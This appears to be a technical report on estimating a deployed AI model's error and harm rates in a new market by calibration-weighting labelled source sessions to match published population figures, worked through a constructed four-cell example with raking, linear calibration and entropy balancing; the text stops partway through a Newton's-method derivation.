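# Estimating an AI model's error and harm rates in a new market from population statistics: calibration weighting without user records

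## The problem: labelled records from one population, summary figures from another

Calibration weighting adjusts a sample to represent a population that it does not match. The analyst weights each record so that the weighted sample reproduces known figures for the population, such as the share of people over 60. Survey statisticians have long used it to correct surveys that reached too many people of one kind and too few of another. More recently, medical researchers have used a closely related method to estimate how well a predictive model would do on patients whose records they cannot see. An AI developer faces a similar task before a model enters a new market.

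The developer has a source sample of individual records from people or sessions that the model has already served. Each record contains covariates x (characteristics such as age group or language), the model's output, and an outcome y. The outcome is a label, from a reviewer or from later events, showing whether the output was wrong or did harm. The target population is the new market's users or sessions. The developer has no individual records from this population, only summary figures, such as an age table from a statistics office or the share of residents who grew up speaking another language. The aim is to use the source sample and these figures to estimate how often the model will err or cause harm in the new market.

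### Why the target records are missing

Anyone who holds records on individuals can share averages much more freely than the records themselves, partly because of privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data and does not apply to anonymous data. Its preamble, which activemind.legal's *Recital 162* reproduces, describes the result of statistical processing as aggregate data, not personal data. The consultation version of the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives a supporting rule of thumb that re-identification is more likely to succeed against detailed individual records than against averages.

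Summary figures can still reveal personal data, though. In one of the board's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five earns €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Fine cross-tabulations carry a similar risk, so a data holder has a reason to release the age shares and the language shares separately and withhold the table that crosses them. The lack of that table causes much of the difficulty in the example below.

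El-Hay and Yanover (2022) write in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* that privacy rules and commercial interests typically limit health researchers to a few datasets. They add that summary statistics are much easier to share and may already be published. In *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) describe the same limits on data access in both finance and healthcare, and list logistics as another cause.

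Sometimes the records do not exist yet. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Apple and the EU were disputing who had delayed the European release of Apple's Siri AI app. Before launch, a company has no local sessions to label, whatever the law allows, but it can look up the age structure of every member state.

### A constructed example

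This report uses a small invented example throughout. A developer has 1,000 labelled source sessions and has recorded for each whether the user is over 60 (attribute A) and whether the user is a non-native speaker of the session's language (attribute B). The two attributes split the sessions into four cells.

| Cell | Sessions | Harm rate | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 500 | 1% | 5 |
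| A only | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| B only | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Both A and B | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 |

Attributes A and B each cover 30% of sessions in the source sample and 50% in the new market. The developer knows only those two shares for the new market. Nobody has published the overlap, which is the share of sessions with both attributes. The developer has set a 5% limit on the harm rate.

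The source rate of 2.5% is half the limit, but the rate in the new market could be higher. The cell with both attributes makes up a tenth of the sample and accounts for 10 of the 25 harmful sessions, and it could make up a much larger share of sessions in the new market.

Some vocabulary, then. A loss is the number that scores a single record: here 1 for a harmful session and 0 for a harmless one. The harm rate is the average loss over some stated unit, which may be a session, a user or a decision. In the example the unit is the session, and 25 harmful sessions in 1,000 give 2.5%. (A rate per user could differ, since some users have many sessions.)

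A moment is a population average of some function of the records. Mean age is a moment, and so is the 50% share of over-60s, because a share is the average of a function that equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Variances also count. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* (2022), which addresses the same data problem in estimating the effects of medical treatments, says a target population's summary typically contains first and second moments. Sheng and colleagues write Φ(x) for the list of functions whose target averages the analyst has. In the example, Φ(x) has two entries, one for A and one for B.

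A weight is how much a record counts in an average. A session with weight 2 counts as two sessions, and one with weight 0.5 counts as half a session. Some formulas scale the weights to average 1 and others to add up to 1. The rate is the same either way, as long as the analyst divides by the sum of the weights.

Calibration weighting adjusts the weights on records until weighted averages match known figures. This differs from calibration in machine learning, where a model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the cases to which it assigns a 10% risk turn out badly. Calibration weighting doesn't depend on predicted probabilities, so it works just as well for a model that doesn't output them.

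Both senses of "calibration" can appear in one paper. Sheng and colleagues write of a "well-calibrated classifier" in the machine-learning sense and, a few pages later, of "minimum divergence calibration" in the survey sense. In *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025) in effect use survey calibration, based on summary statistics, to estimate a model's calibration in the machine-learning sense. One measure they estimate is "calibration-in-the-large", which is how far the model's average prediction lies from the actual frequency of the outcome.

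### Why a weighted source average can equal a target average

A model's error rate depends on the population in which it is measured. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call a covariate a prediction error modifier if a given model's error varies with it. If the distribution of such a covariate differs between the two populations, the source error rate is a poor guide to the target error rate, even when outcomes depend on covariates in the same way in both. In their illustration, the model's errors grow with x and large values of x are more common in the target, so the source error rate underestimates the target error rate. In the constructed example, A and B are both prediction error modifiers, and both are more common in the new market.

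The remedy is to weight each source record by its density ratio, w(x), which is the share of cases with covariates x in the target divided by their share in the source. If sessions with both attributes make up 10% of the source and 25% of the target, their density ratio is 2.5. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) describes the ratio as above 1 for cases that are more common in the target and below 1 for those that are rarer. For continuous covariates, densities replace shares.

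With these weights, the source average of the loss equals the target average:

E_target[loss] = E_source[w(x) × loss]

Here E stands for an average over the named population. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the result to Shimodaira (2000), and the technique is usually called importance weighting. In the proof, s(x) and t(x) are the shares of cases with covariates x in the source and in the target, and r(x) is the harm rate among such cases. The target harm rate is the sum of t(x) × r(x) over all values of x. Multiplying and dividing each term by s(x) gives the sum of s(x) × [t(x)/s(x)] × r(x). The bracket is w(x), so the sum is an average over the source population in which each case has weight w(x).

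To see it in numbers, suppose for a moment that somebody did publish the overlap in the new market, and that it was 25%. The other three cells then follow by subtraction, and each of the four holds 25% of sessions. The density ratios are 0.5 for neither, 1.25 for A only, 1.25 for B only and 2.5 for both. Applied to the source sessions, they give

0.5 × 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 1.25 × 2% + 0.2 × 1.25 × 3% + 0.1 × 2.5 × 10% = 4.0%

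which is also the plain average of the four cell rates, as it should be when the cells are equally large. The model has not changed and neither has any cell's harm rate, yet the overall rate has gone from 2.5% to 4.0%. Nothing in the argument requires the model to be any good, either. Steingrimsson and colleagues stress that their version of the result holds for misspecified models too, which is fortunate, since a developer wants the error rate most when the model may be wrong.

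The real developer cannot do this calculation, because two shares of 50% do not determine the overlap, and the density ratio cannot be computed without it. The developer can instead use calibration weights, which reproduce the known figures while staying as close as possible to the starting weights. How close they come to the density ratio, and so to the right answer, depends on which figures the analyst can match.

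### The two assumptions inside the identity

The proof used the same r(x) for both populations. This is the covariate shift assumption, which allows the mix of covariates to differ between source and target but requires the harm rate at given covariates to be the same. In the example, the harm rate for native speakers over 60 must be 2% of sessions in both markets. If older people in the new market mostly ask about medication, while those in the old one mostly ask about recipes, there is no reason to expect the same rate, and reweighting by age and language cannot correct for any difference.

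For a yes/no harm, equal rates within every cell are enough, but other losses require more. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that two populations can have the same average outcome at every x and still differ in mean squared error. This can happen when outcomes scatter more widely around that average in one population.

The assumption may not hold in a new market. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons to expect a clinical model's performance to differ between settings: patient populations vary, measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. Weighting adjusts only for differences in population, and only for the characteristics that the weights take into account. If reviewers in the new market applied a stricter definition of harm, for example, the measurement would change and the assumption would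 fail even if the users were identical.

The proof also divided by s(x), so s(x) must not be zero wherever t(x) is positive. This coverage condition, called positivity in the literature, requires every kind of case that occurs in the target to occur in the source too. El-Hay and Yanover note that the condition applies in only one direction. The source sample may include kinds of people whom the new market lacks, and they get weight zero. But *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) states that when regions are missing from the data, "weighting cannot recover them". For example, if the market has teenagers and the source sample has none, there are no teenagers' records to weight up.

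Real databases come close to this. *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) compares patients with depression in several US health databases. People aged 65 and up make up 0.7% of these patients in a database of employees and their families, and 97.2% in a database of retirees. Reweighting the first database to match the second would mean giving each older patient a weight of roughly 140 and everyone else almost none. The reverse is worse, because people under 20 make up 12.4% of the first database and 0.0%, to one decimal place, of the second. Density ratios this large are common enough that there is a literature on them, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with ratios that have no upper limit.

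A gap in coverage is sometimes easy to detect, for example when the target figure for a group is above zero but the source sample has no member of that group. Other gaps can go unnoticed. If we delete the 100 sessions with both attributes from the constructed example, the remaining 900 can still reproduce both target shares exactly, with half the weight on A-only sessions and half on B-only sessions. The estimate is then 2.5%, but it omits the cell with the 10% harm rate.

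### Two easier settings

Many published methods for moving a model between populations need better data than this developer has, so it helps to know which problem each one solves.

Estimation is easiest when the developer has a sample of labelled records from the target population and can run the model on them and count the errors. Medical statisticians call this external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do it, from establishing a good dataset to judging clinical usefulness. External validation needs no weights and no covariate shift assumption, because the outcomes come from the target population.

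In the next case, which Steingrimsson and colleagues study, the developer has individual target records with covariates but no outcomes. A hospital group, for example, may know the age, sex and history of all its patients but not which of them later developed a disease. The analyst can then estimate the density ratio, w(x), up to a constant by pooling the two sets of records and fitting a model that predicts from x which set a record came from. The analyst weights each source record by its odds of belonging to the target, which are proportional to w(x). Alternatively, the analyst can use the source records to model harm as a function of x, apply that model to every target record and average the results. With unlabelled sessions from the new market, the developer in the constructed example could estimate the overlap by counting.

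Neither approach can be used with summary figures alone because, as Sheng and colleagues point out, both need x for individual members of the target population. The covariate shift and coverage assumptions are still necessary, and there is a new difficulty because many different target populations fit the same few figures.

Methods that work from summary figures differ in which figures they use. El-Hay and Yanover allow figures that include outcomes, such as the average of each feature among patients who had the complication and, separately, among those who did not. Published medical studies often report these averages. A developer who has not yet entered a market has no outcomes from it, so cannot split the averages this way. Good results in the medical setting therefore may not carry over to a new market, where the problem is harder.

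## Stating the claim and gathering the population figures

Before computing any weights, the developer has to write down the quantity to be estimated, which statisticians call the estimand. "The harm rate in the new market" is too vague because it leaves open whether to count sessions or users, and whether to include replies that a safety filter blocked.

Published studies are often just as imprecise. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) examined 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to validate a clinical risk model on outside data. Only 55.6% specified the kind of transfer they were testing, such as to other hospitals or to a later period. Another 25.6% were vague about it, and the rest only discussed outside validation as future work.

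### Fixing the claim

The first step is to decide which harm the claim covers. A 5% limit makes sense for muddled recipes but not for wrong drug doses, so harms that call for different limits need separate claims.

The definition of a rate also includes who judges the conversations. The success rates in *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, come from Claude's own assessment of each conversation. Human reviewers might well give a different rate for the same conversations. If the new market will have its own reviewers, it's worth asking them to relabel some of the source sessions before launch to check for differences in standards.

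The outcomes in the source sample describe only the model version that produced them. Alpers and Westphal separate the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of a learning algorithm that keeps producing new models, and a developer who ships monthly updates has to say which one the claim covers. If the launch version is newer than the source records, the developer can run it on the stored inputs and label the new outputs. This works well for single questions but less well for long conversations, where the user's second message depends on the model's first reply. The claim should also specify the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools and the filters, because they all affect the outputs.

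Alpers and Westphal also ask for a rule on interfering events, their term for events that could alter a model's prediction or prevent it. For a chatbot, these might include a filter that blocks the reply or a user who leaves before it arrives. Counting such sessions as harmless gives a lower rate than leaving them out of the total.

For the constructed example, a full claim might give the share of sessions in which two trained reviewers, using version 2 of the harm guide, would label at least one reply harmful. It would cover all sessions that adults in the new market hold on consumer plans in the three months after launch, including those that a filter cuts short. The model would be version 4.1, with its launch system prompt and web search on.

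Alpers and Westphal, borrowing from the social sciences, would call that a theoretical estimand, the quantity somebody wants. The empirical estimand is the quantity that the available data can give, in this case the harm rate among old sessions after reweighting them to match two known shares. Writing both down side by side helps because it shows the differences that the developer assumes don't matter.

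### Sessions or users

The choice of unit can change the harm rate by a factor of nine. Suppose that 100 people use a model for a month. Eighty are light users with 5 sessions each, and 4% of their sessions are harmful. The other twenty are heavy users with 30 sessions each. They have learned what the model is bad at, so only 1% of their sessions are harmful. In total, the light users have 400 sessions, 16 of them harmful, and the heavy users have 600, 6 of them harmful.

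The harm rate per session is 22 / 1,000 = 2.2%.

The average of the users' own rates is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%.

If harm occurs independently in each session, the share of users with at least one harmful session is 0.8 × (1 − 0.96⁵) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) = 20%.

With a limit of 5%, the model passes on the first two measures and fails badly on the last, the per-user rate. A per-user claim has to name a period because this rate grows with the length of the period. Over two months it reaches 36%, although the model and its users behave as before and the other two rates don't change. It would be lower if the harm fell repeatedly on the same few people.

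Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was still about 4 points after adjusting for the task, the model, the country and other features of the conversation. Experienced users may have learned to prompt better, or people who got poor results may have left. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

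The developer can set a target for account age without official statistics, because 100% of the market's accounts will be less than a month old in the first month after launch. The developer can use this target if the source sample records account age and contains enough sessions from people's first weeks. Without it, the estimated launch rate will be based partly on users who are already good at avoiding the model's mistakes.

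The unit also determines which population figures are relevant. A rate per session requires shares of sessions and a rate per user requires shares of users, but most published figures are neither.

### Where the figures come from

Census tables cover residents and usually give their shares by age, sex and region, often with cross-tabulations of two or three of these. A table for one variable alone is called a margin, while a cross-tabulation also gives the share of people in each combination. Official surveys reach fewer people but ask about behaviour, such as internet use or how people spend the day. Girardini, Kan and colleagues (*Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, 2026) weighted phone location records from Phoenix, Boston and New York to match both census figures on who lives there and a national time-use survey on what those people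 do.

Medical studies nearly always print a table describing their patients, with a mean and standard deviation for measurements and percentages for everything else. The standard deviation lets the analyst match the second moment as well as the mean. For example, El-Hay and Yanover list a group of Scottish colitis patients with a mean age of 47 and a standard deviation of 18.5. The average of age squared is then 47² + 18.5², or about 2,551, and weights that reproduce both 47 and 2,551 also reproduce the spread of ages. The number of missing values matters too. In the same table, 87% of the English patients had a deprivation score but only 72% of the Welsh patients did, so the Welsh average leaves out more than a quarter of the patients.

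Market research may be the only source on who uses rival products. Most of it consists of rounded percentages of a survey panel. The analyst should ask for the question wording and the number of respondents before relying on these figures.

The best source is usually a local partner with its own records, such as a phone company or a hospital group that will distribute the product. The partner can compute the averages the developer specifies and release only those. In the constructed example, the developer needs only one number from the partner, the missing overlap between the two attributes. When there are dozens of covariates, the choice of figures to request depends on which covariates predict harm. The partner's current customers may still differ from the people who will use the product.

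An analyst can sometimes build a cross-tabulation from separate tables. OpenAI's data dictionary for Signals, its public collection of ChatGPT usage figures, lists one file with the share of messages on each topic and another with the age mix within each topic. Multiplying the two gives the share of messages for every combination of age group and topic. Both files are global, so this method does not give the shares for any one country.

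### What is wrong with them

The constructed example assumed that over-60s account for 50% of sessions in the new market. Suppose instead that the 50% came from a census of adults, that 20% of over-60s use the product for 4 sessions a week each, and that 40% of younger adults use it for 8. Out of 100 adults, 10 older users then have 40 sessions a week in total, and 20 younger users have 160. So over-60s make up 50% of adults and 33% of users, but account for 20% of sessions.

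Older people account for 30% of sessions in the source sample. An analyst who matches the census figure will therefore give their sessions more weight, when the right correction is to give them less. The estimate would have been better with no weighting by age. To convert residents into sessions, the analyst needs adoption and activity rates for each group, which might come from a survey, a partner or a similar market where the product is already on sale.

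Mismatched definitions cause errors that are harder to notice. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) notes that people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of the country's messages, and calls this broadly consistent with under-25s making up about 40% of the population. But the population figure includes children, while the message figure leaves them out. The report also compares the share of users in India with typically masculine names, a little under 60%, with a worldwide share of messages. These comparisons are harmless in a general report, but using them to set weighting targets would mix different populations or units.

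Sometimes the analyst can change the source variable to fit the published one. El-Hay and Yanover did this when they estimated how stroke risk scores would perform in other databases. Their source was a British primary care database, which may record strokes poorly for patients who die, so they added death to the outcome. They also widened the time window for patients' histories and counted a diagnosis of tobacco dependence as evidence of former smoking. These changes were sensible, but each made the source differ a little more from the study whose figures they were matching. They made no estimate for two of the databases because the published study did not include the necessary figures.

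Figures on who uses a new technology can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from users aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. A year-old age profile of a country's chatbot users may therefore be out of date, even if a five-year-old census still describes its residents quite well.

Rounding matters most for small groups. A share printed as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the right weight for that group could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the computed one. Sampling error can be even larger. With 200 observations, a share of 20% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 5.5 points, and the final interval has to account for this as well as the error from the source sample. The target figures may even be less precise than the source data. In Phoenix, Girardini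 and colleagues had about 140,000 phone users but about 2,000 people in the time-use survey.

The last fault is that the source may never have recorded the covariate. Girardini and colleagues had phone records without age or income, so they inferred both from where each person seemed to live. Attribute B in the constructed example would raise the same problem, since few products ask users whether they are native speakers. The developer might build a classifier to guess this from users' writing. If it flags 80% of non-native speakers and wrongly flags 10% of native speakers, it would flag 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of sessions in the source sample, where 30% of sessions come from non-native speakers. About 77% of the flagged sessions and about 9% of the rest would come from non-native speakers. Weighting the flagged share up to 50% would therefore make the weighted sample only 0.5 × 77% +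 0.5 × 9% = 43% non-native. To reach 50%, the analyst has to raise the flagged share to about 60%. This correction requires good estimates of the classifier's error rates, and it assumes that the classifier's mistakes are no more common in harmful sessions than in harmless ones by the same kind of speaker.

### Usage figures for conversational AI

A chatbot's harm rate depends on what users ask as well as who they are, and age and language shares may be a poor guide to what they ask. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, studied conversations from November 2025 and found that success fell as tasks got longer. Among requests made through its API, the success rate was around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Two markets with identical age tables could have quite different shares of long tasks.

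Girardini and colleagues found that weighting a sample to match people's daily activities as well as demographics brought it 10.4% closer to the time-use survey than weighting by demographics alone, and 9.7% closer than leaving it unweighted. Because the two gains are so similar, demographic weighting alone seems to have brought the sample hardly any closer to how people spend their time. The study was about movement around a city, not chatbot use, but requests to a chatbot probably don't follow age and income much more closely.

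A developer would like to know the mix of requests in the new market. Until recently, nobody outside the AI companies had this data, but Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some of it by country. OpenAI released its first country-level figures in August 2026, and its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September.

| Publication | Unit | Figures by country | Left out |
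|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Conversation | Shares of work, coursework and personal use, where the sample has at least 200 conversations | Conversations flagged as possible safety violations; VPN traffic |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Message | Share involving images or other media (126 countries); trend in the share from users aged 35 and over (111 countries) | Accounts that organisations manage; users with no stated age, from the age figures |

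These figures vary enough between countries to be worth matching. Anthropic found that coursework takes a larger share of use in poorer countries and personal use a larger share in richer ones. In India, about 35% of ChatGPT messages concerned work, against around 30% worldwide. OpenAI has also published the prompts that its classifiers use to sort messages, so a developer can run the same prompt on the source records and get a variable with nearly the same definition. (If a different model reads the prompt, some messages may end up in different categories.)

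Still, these usage figures describe other companies' users. In November 2025, coursework made up 19% of Claude conversations and personal use 35%, which leaves about 46% for work, roughly one and a half times ChatGPT's 30%. The two sources use different units and classifiers, which must explain some of the gap, but a new provider cannot assume that its users will resemble either group. It is sensible to compute the estimate with both mixes and see how much it changes.

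The mix of uses also changes over time. By February 2026, coursework on Claude had dropped to 12% and personal use had risen to 42%, which Anthropic attributes partly to school holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) describes personal use rising sharply at weekends from around 35% on weekdays, and tax questions surging just before the US filing deadline. A figure from one week in November is therefore weak evidence about the three months after a spring launch.

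The exclusions are a more serious problem for estimating harm. Before computing its country figures, Anthropic removed conversations flagged as potential safety violations, where harm is presumably more likely than average. Weights that reproduce the mix of remaining conversations cannot show how common flagged ones are in the new market. The developer would need a separate figure for those or have to restrict the claim to ordinary use.

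Public collections of chat transcripts are an alternative, but according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), they skew towards casual use. The post also describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and Anthropic collected the data for them. A similar arrangement could in principle give a developer or auditor the exact cross-tabulation they need without anyone sharing transcripts.

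### A form for each figure

Each figure should have a written record before it is used to calculate the weights. The records below are for the imagined census figure and the real figure on work use in India.

| | Residents over 60 | Work-related messages in India |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 50% | About 35% |
| Definition | Aged 60 or above on census day | OpenAI's classifier labels the message as likely part of work |
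| Population | All adult residents | Messages from adults with a stated age, on consumer plans |
| Date | Census of 2021 | Late 2025, published February 2026 |
| Sample size | Full count | The Indian part of a global sample of 100,000 messages a month |
| Match to the source variable | Source has "over 60", so people aged exactly 60 fall on the wrong side; counts residents, not sessions | Run the published prompt on the source messages; counts messages, not sessions |

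How the analyst uses the figure depends on the last row. With the adoption and activity rates assumed earlier, the census figure of 50% would enter the weights as 20%. Without those rates, the developer has only a range of plausible session shares for over-60s.

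## Computing weights by survey calibration

Once the developer has usable figures, it needs weights that reproduce them. Many sets of weights do, so the figures alone don't determine which to use. In the constructed example, putting half the weight on one session with both attributes and half on one session with neither gives exactly 50% for each attribute, but gives no weight to the other 998 sessions.

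Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, proposed choosing, from all the weights that reproduce the known figures, those closest to the analyst's starting weights. They published a journal article on the idea in 1992, and according to Devaud and Tillé (2019), in *Deville and Särndal's calibration*, statistical offices now use the approach on almost all their surveys. It covers a family of methods because there is more than one way to measure closeness.

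### The general problem

Each record i has a starting weight d_i. In a survey, this is one divided by the person's chance of being selected. In a developer's source sample, it can be 1 for every session, as in the example, if reviewers were equally likely to label any session. Often they were not. If they labelled every session that a safety filter flagged and one in ten of the rest, the starting weight should be 1 for flagged sessions and 10 for the others. Otherwise flagged sessions will count for far too much within every group of users.

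The calibration weights w_i, scaled to average 1 over the n records, solve this problem:

minimise Σ G(w_i, d_i) subject to (1/n) Σ w_i Φ(x_i) = m

Here m is the list of target averages, and G is a distance that is zero when w_i equals d_i and grows as the two move apart. (To keep the average weight at 1, the analyst adds to Φ a function that equals 1 for every record and gives it a target of 1.) Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising under constraints, lead to weights of the form

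w_i = d_i × F(λ·Φ(x_i))

where λ is a list with one number for each matched function, and λ·Φ(x_i) multiplies each function by its number and adds up the results. F is an increasing function that depends on the choice of G. In the example, the analyst therefore has to find three numbers, for A, B and the constant, instead of 1,000 weights. All sessions in the same cell get the same weight.

The outcome y does not appear in this problem, so the analyst can compute the weights before anyone looks at the harm labels and use the same weights for every kind of harm the developer tracks.

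It is less obvious why the closest weights should be the right ones. In a survey with known selection chances, the starting weights already give unbiased estimates, so weights close to them should introduce little bias. That reasoning does not apply to a source sample from a different market. El-Hay and Yanover rely instead on a "proximity" assumption, roughly that the target resembles the nearest population that fits the published figures. This is plausible for two similar countries but could easily fail in a new market.

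### Post-stratification

If the developer knows the target share of every cell, they don't need to choose a distance. Each cell's weight is its density ratio, and Deville and Särndal's framework gives these weights for any distance that depends only on the ratio of new weight to old. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. With a published overlap of 25%, post-stratification gives the harm rate of 4.0% calculated earlier.

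The developer doesn't know how the attributes overlap in the new market, but even analysts who know every cell's target share may not want to match them all. Five attributes with four categories each make 1,024 cells, more than the number of sessions in the example, so many cells would be empty or hold one session. The cell figures can also be imprecise. Deville and Särndal mention the French employment survey, which sampled about 130,000 people and gave precise counts by occupation, age or education, but only modestly precise counts for combinations of two. They treat the single-variable counts as true and don't use the combined ones.

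### Raking

Raking needs only the margins. It scales the weights to fit each margin in turn, repeating until they all fit. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 sessions have attribute A and the target is 500. The first step multiplies the weights of those sessions by 500/300 and the weights of the other 700 by 500/700. A then matches its target, but B is at about 310, so the next step scales the weights to fit B, which moves A slightly off its target.

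| Weighted sessions | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| After fitting A | 357.1 | 333.3 | 142.9 | 166.7 | 500 | 309.5 |
| After fitting B | 258.6 | 241.4 | 230.8 | 269.2 | 510.6 | 500 |
| After a second cycle | 263.9 | 236.1 | 236.1 | 263.9 | 500.0 | 500 |

Two cycles are enough here. Deville and Särndal remark that practitioners often stop after two, but this is a bad habit when there are many margins or large corrections. Continuing until the totals stop changing takes negligible extra computation.

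Every step multiplies the weights of all sessions with A by a common factor, and likewise for B, so each final weight is a constant, times one factor if the session has A and another if it has B. When each attribute covers half the market, "both" and "neither" must have equal total weight, and so must "A only" and "B only". The second equality makes the two factors the same number k. The first requires 0.1 × k² = 0.5, so k is exactly √5, or about 2.236.

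Each attribute therefore multiplies a session's weight by 2.236. After scaling to average 1, the weights are 0.53 for neither, 1.18 for either attribute alone and 2.64 for both. The cell with both attributes receives 26.4% of the weight, and the estimated harm rate is

0.264 × 1% + 0.236 × 2% + 0.236 × 3% + 0.264 × 10% = 4.08%

### The linear method

The simplest distance is the squared change, (w_i − d_i)² / 2d_i, which resembles the chi-square statistic. It leads to F(u) = 1 + u, so the weights are a linear function of the matched functions. The constraints then become ordinary linear equations with a closed-form solution. With starting weights of 1 it is

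w_i = 1 + (m − Φ̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (Φ(x_i) − Φ̄)

where Φ̄ is the source average of the matched functions and S is their covariance matrix in the source sample. In words, the formula takes the gap between target and source averages, adjusts it for how much the attributes vary and overlap in the source, and raises or lowers each record's weight according to how far it lies from the source average.

In the example, both gaps are 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Each attribute has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and their covariance is 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.01. By symmetry, the two coefficients are equal to 0.2 / (0.21 + 0.01) = 0.909, so

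w = 1 + 0.909 × (A − 0.3) + 0.909 × (B − 0.3)

where A and B are 1 for sessions with the attribute and 0 for the rest. This gives weights of 0.45, 1.36, 1.36 and 2.27. The cell with both attributes gets 22.7% of the weight, and the harm rate comes out at 3.86%.

The same number comes from a regression. An ordinary least-squares fit of harm on A and B in the source sample gives slopes of 2.91 percentage points for A and 3.91 for B. Moving both shares from 30% to 50% takes the source rate to

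2.5% + 0.2 × 2.91% + 0.2 × 3.91% = 3.86%

Deville and Särndal show that linear calibration is equivalent to what survey statisticians call the generalised regression estimator, so the two give exactly the same estimate on any data. A reviewer with the slopes and the averages can therefore check a linear estimate on a pocket calculator. The equivalence also means that linear calibration predicts the target rate by extending straight lines.

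Statisticians have confused raking with the linear method from the start. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the raking procedure in 1940 alongside the equations for the linear solution, apparently believing that raking would converge to that solution. Deming acknowledged in 1943 that it does not.

### Two answers from the same figures

Raking gives 4.08% and linear calibration gives 3.86%. Both sets of weights reproduce both target shares exactly, so we can't tell from the margins which estimate is nearer the truth. Neither equals the 4.0% from the imagined overlap of 25%. The model passes the developer's 5% limit with either estimate, but if the limit were 4%, the choice of distance function would determine whether it passes.

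The choice of distance can matter here even when the source sample is large. Deville and Särndal prove that all their distances give practically the same estimate in large samples, but their sample comes from the target population itself. The gaps between their sample and population averages therefore arise by chance and shrink as the sample grows. The gap between 30% in one market and 50% in another doesn't shrink, so with a million source sessions and the same cell shares and harm rates, the two distances would still give estimates of 4.08% and 3.86%.

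Real data show similar differences. Wang, Miao and Sun (2019), in *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration*, compared two distances on a well-known test case, an American job-training programme. A randomised experiment had estimated that the programme raised yearly earnings by $1,794. They replaced the experimental control group with people from a general population survey, weighted to match the trainees on 52 covariates. The squared distance gave an estimate of $1,713 and relative entropy gave $1,571. The experiment's 95% interval runs from about $480 to $3,110, so these results don't show which distance did better. Still, the $142 gap between the estimates is noticeable, and many users leave the distance at its default setting.

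### Entropy balancing

Raking handles categories, but to match a mean age and a standard deviation as well, the analyst needs a version that accepts any function of the covariates. Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, developed one to reweight people who had not received a treatment so that they resembled those who had. A developer can replace the treated group's averages with published averages for the target population.

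The method measures distance by relative entropy. It is convenient here to let the weights add up to 1 and to write q_i for the starting weights on that scale, which are 1/n when all records start equal. The problem is then to

minimise Σ w_i log(w_i / q_i) subject to Σ w_i Φ(x_i) = m and Σ w_i = 1

Attach a multiplier to each constraint, differentiate with respect to w_i and set the result to zero:

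log(w_i / q_i) + 1 − λ·Φ(x_i) − λ₀ = 0

Solving for w_i gives q_i × exp(λ·Φ(x_i)) times a constant. Since the weights must add up to 1, the constant is one divided by the sum of these terms:

w_i = q_i exp(λ·Φ(x_i)) / Σ_j q_j exp(λ·Φ(x_j))

When all records start equal, the weights are simply proportional to exp(λ·Φ(x)). With age and age squared in Φ, for example, a record's weight is proportional to exp(λ₁ × age + λ₂ × age²). (The odds from a logistic model of which population a record belongs to have the same exponential form.)

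It remains to find λ. Putting the formula for w_i back into the problem removes the constraints and leaves what is called the dual problem, which is to minimise

J(λ) = log Σ q_i exp(λ·Φ(x_i)) − λ·m

The slope of J is the weighted average of Φ minus the target m. The slope is zero at J's lowest point, so the weighted averages equal the targets there, as required. The curvature of J is the weighted covariance matrix of Φ. If no matched function is a combination of the others, J is bowl-shaped and has at most one lowest point.

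Newton's method finds that point by repeatedly dividing slope by curvature:

λ_new = λ − C⁻¹ × (weighted average of Φ − m)

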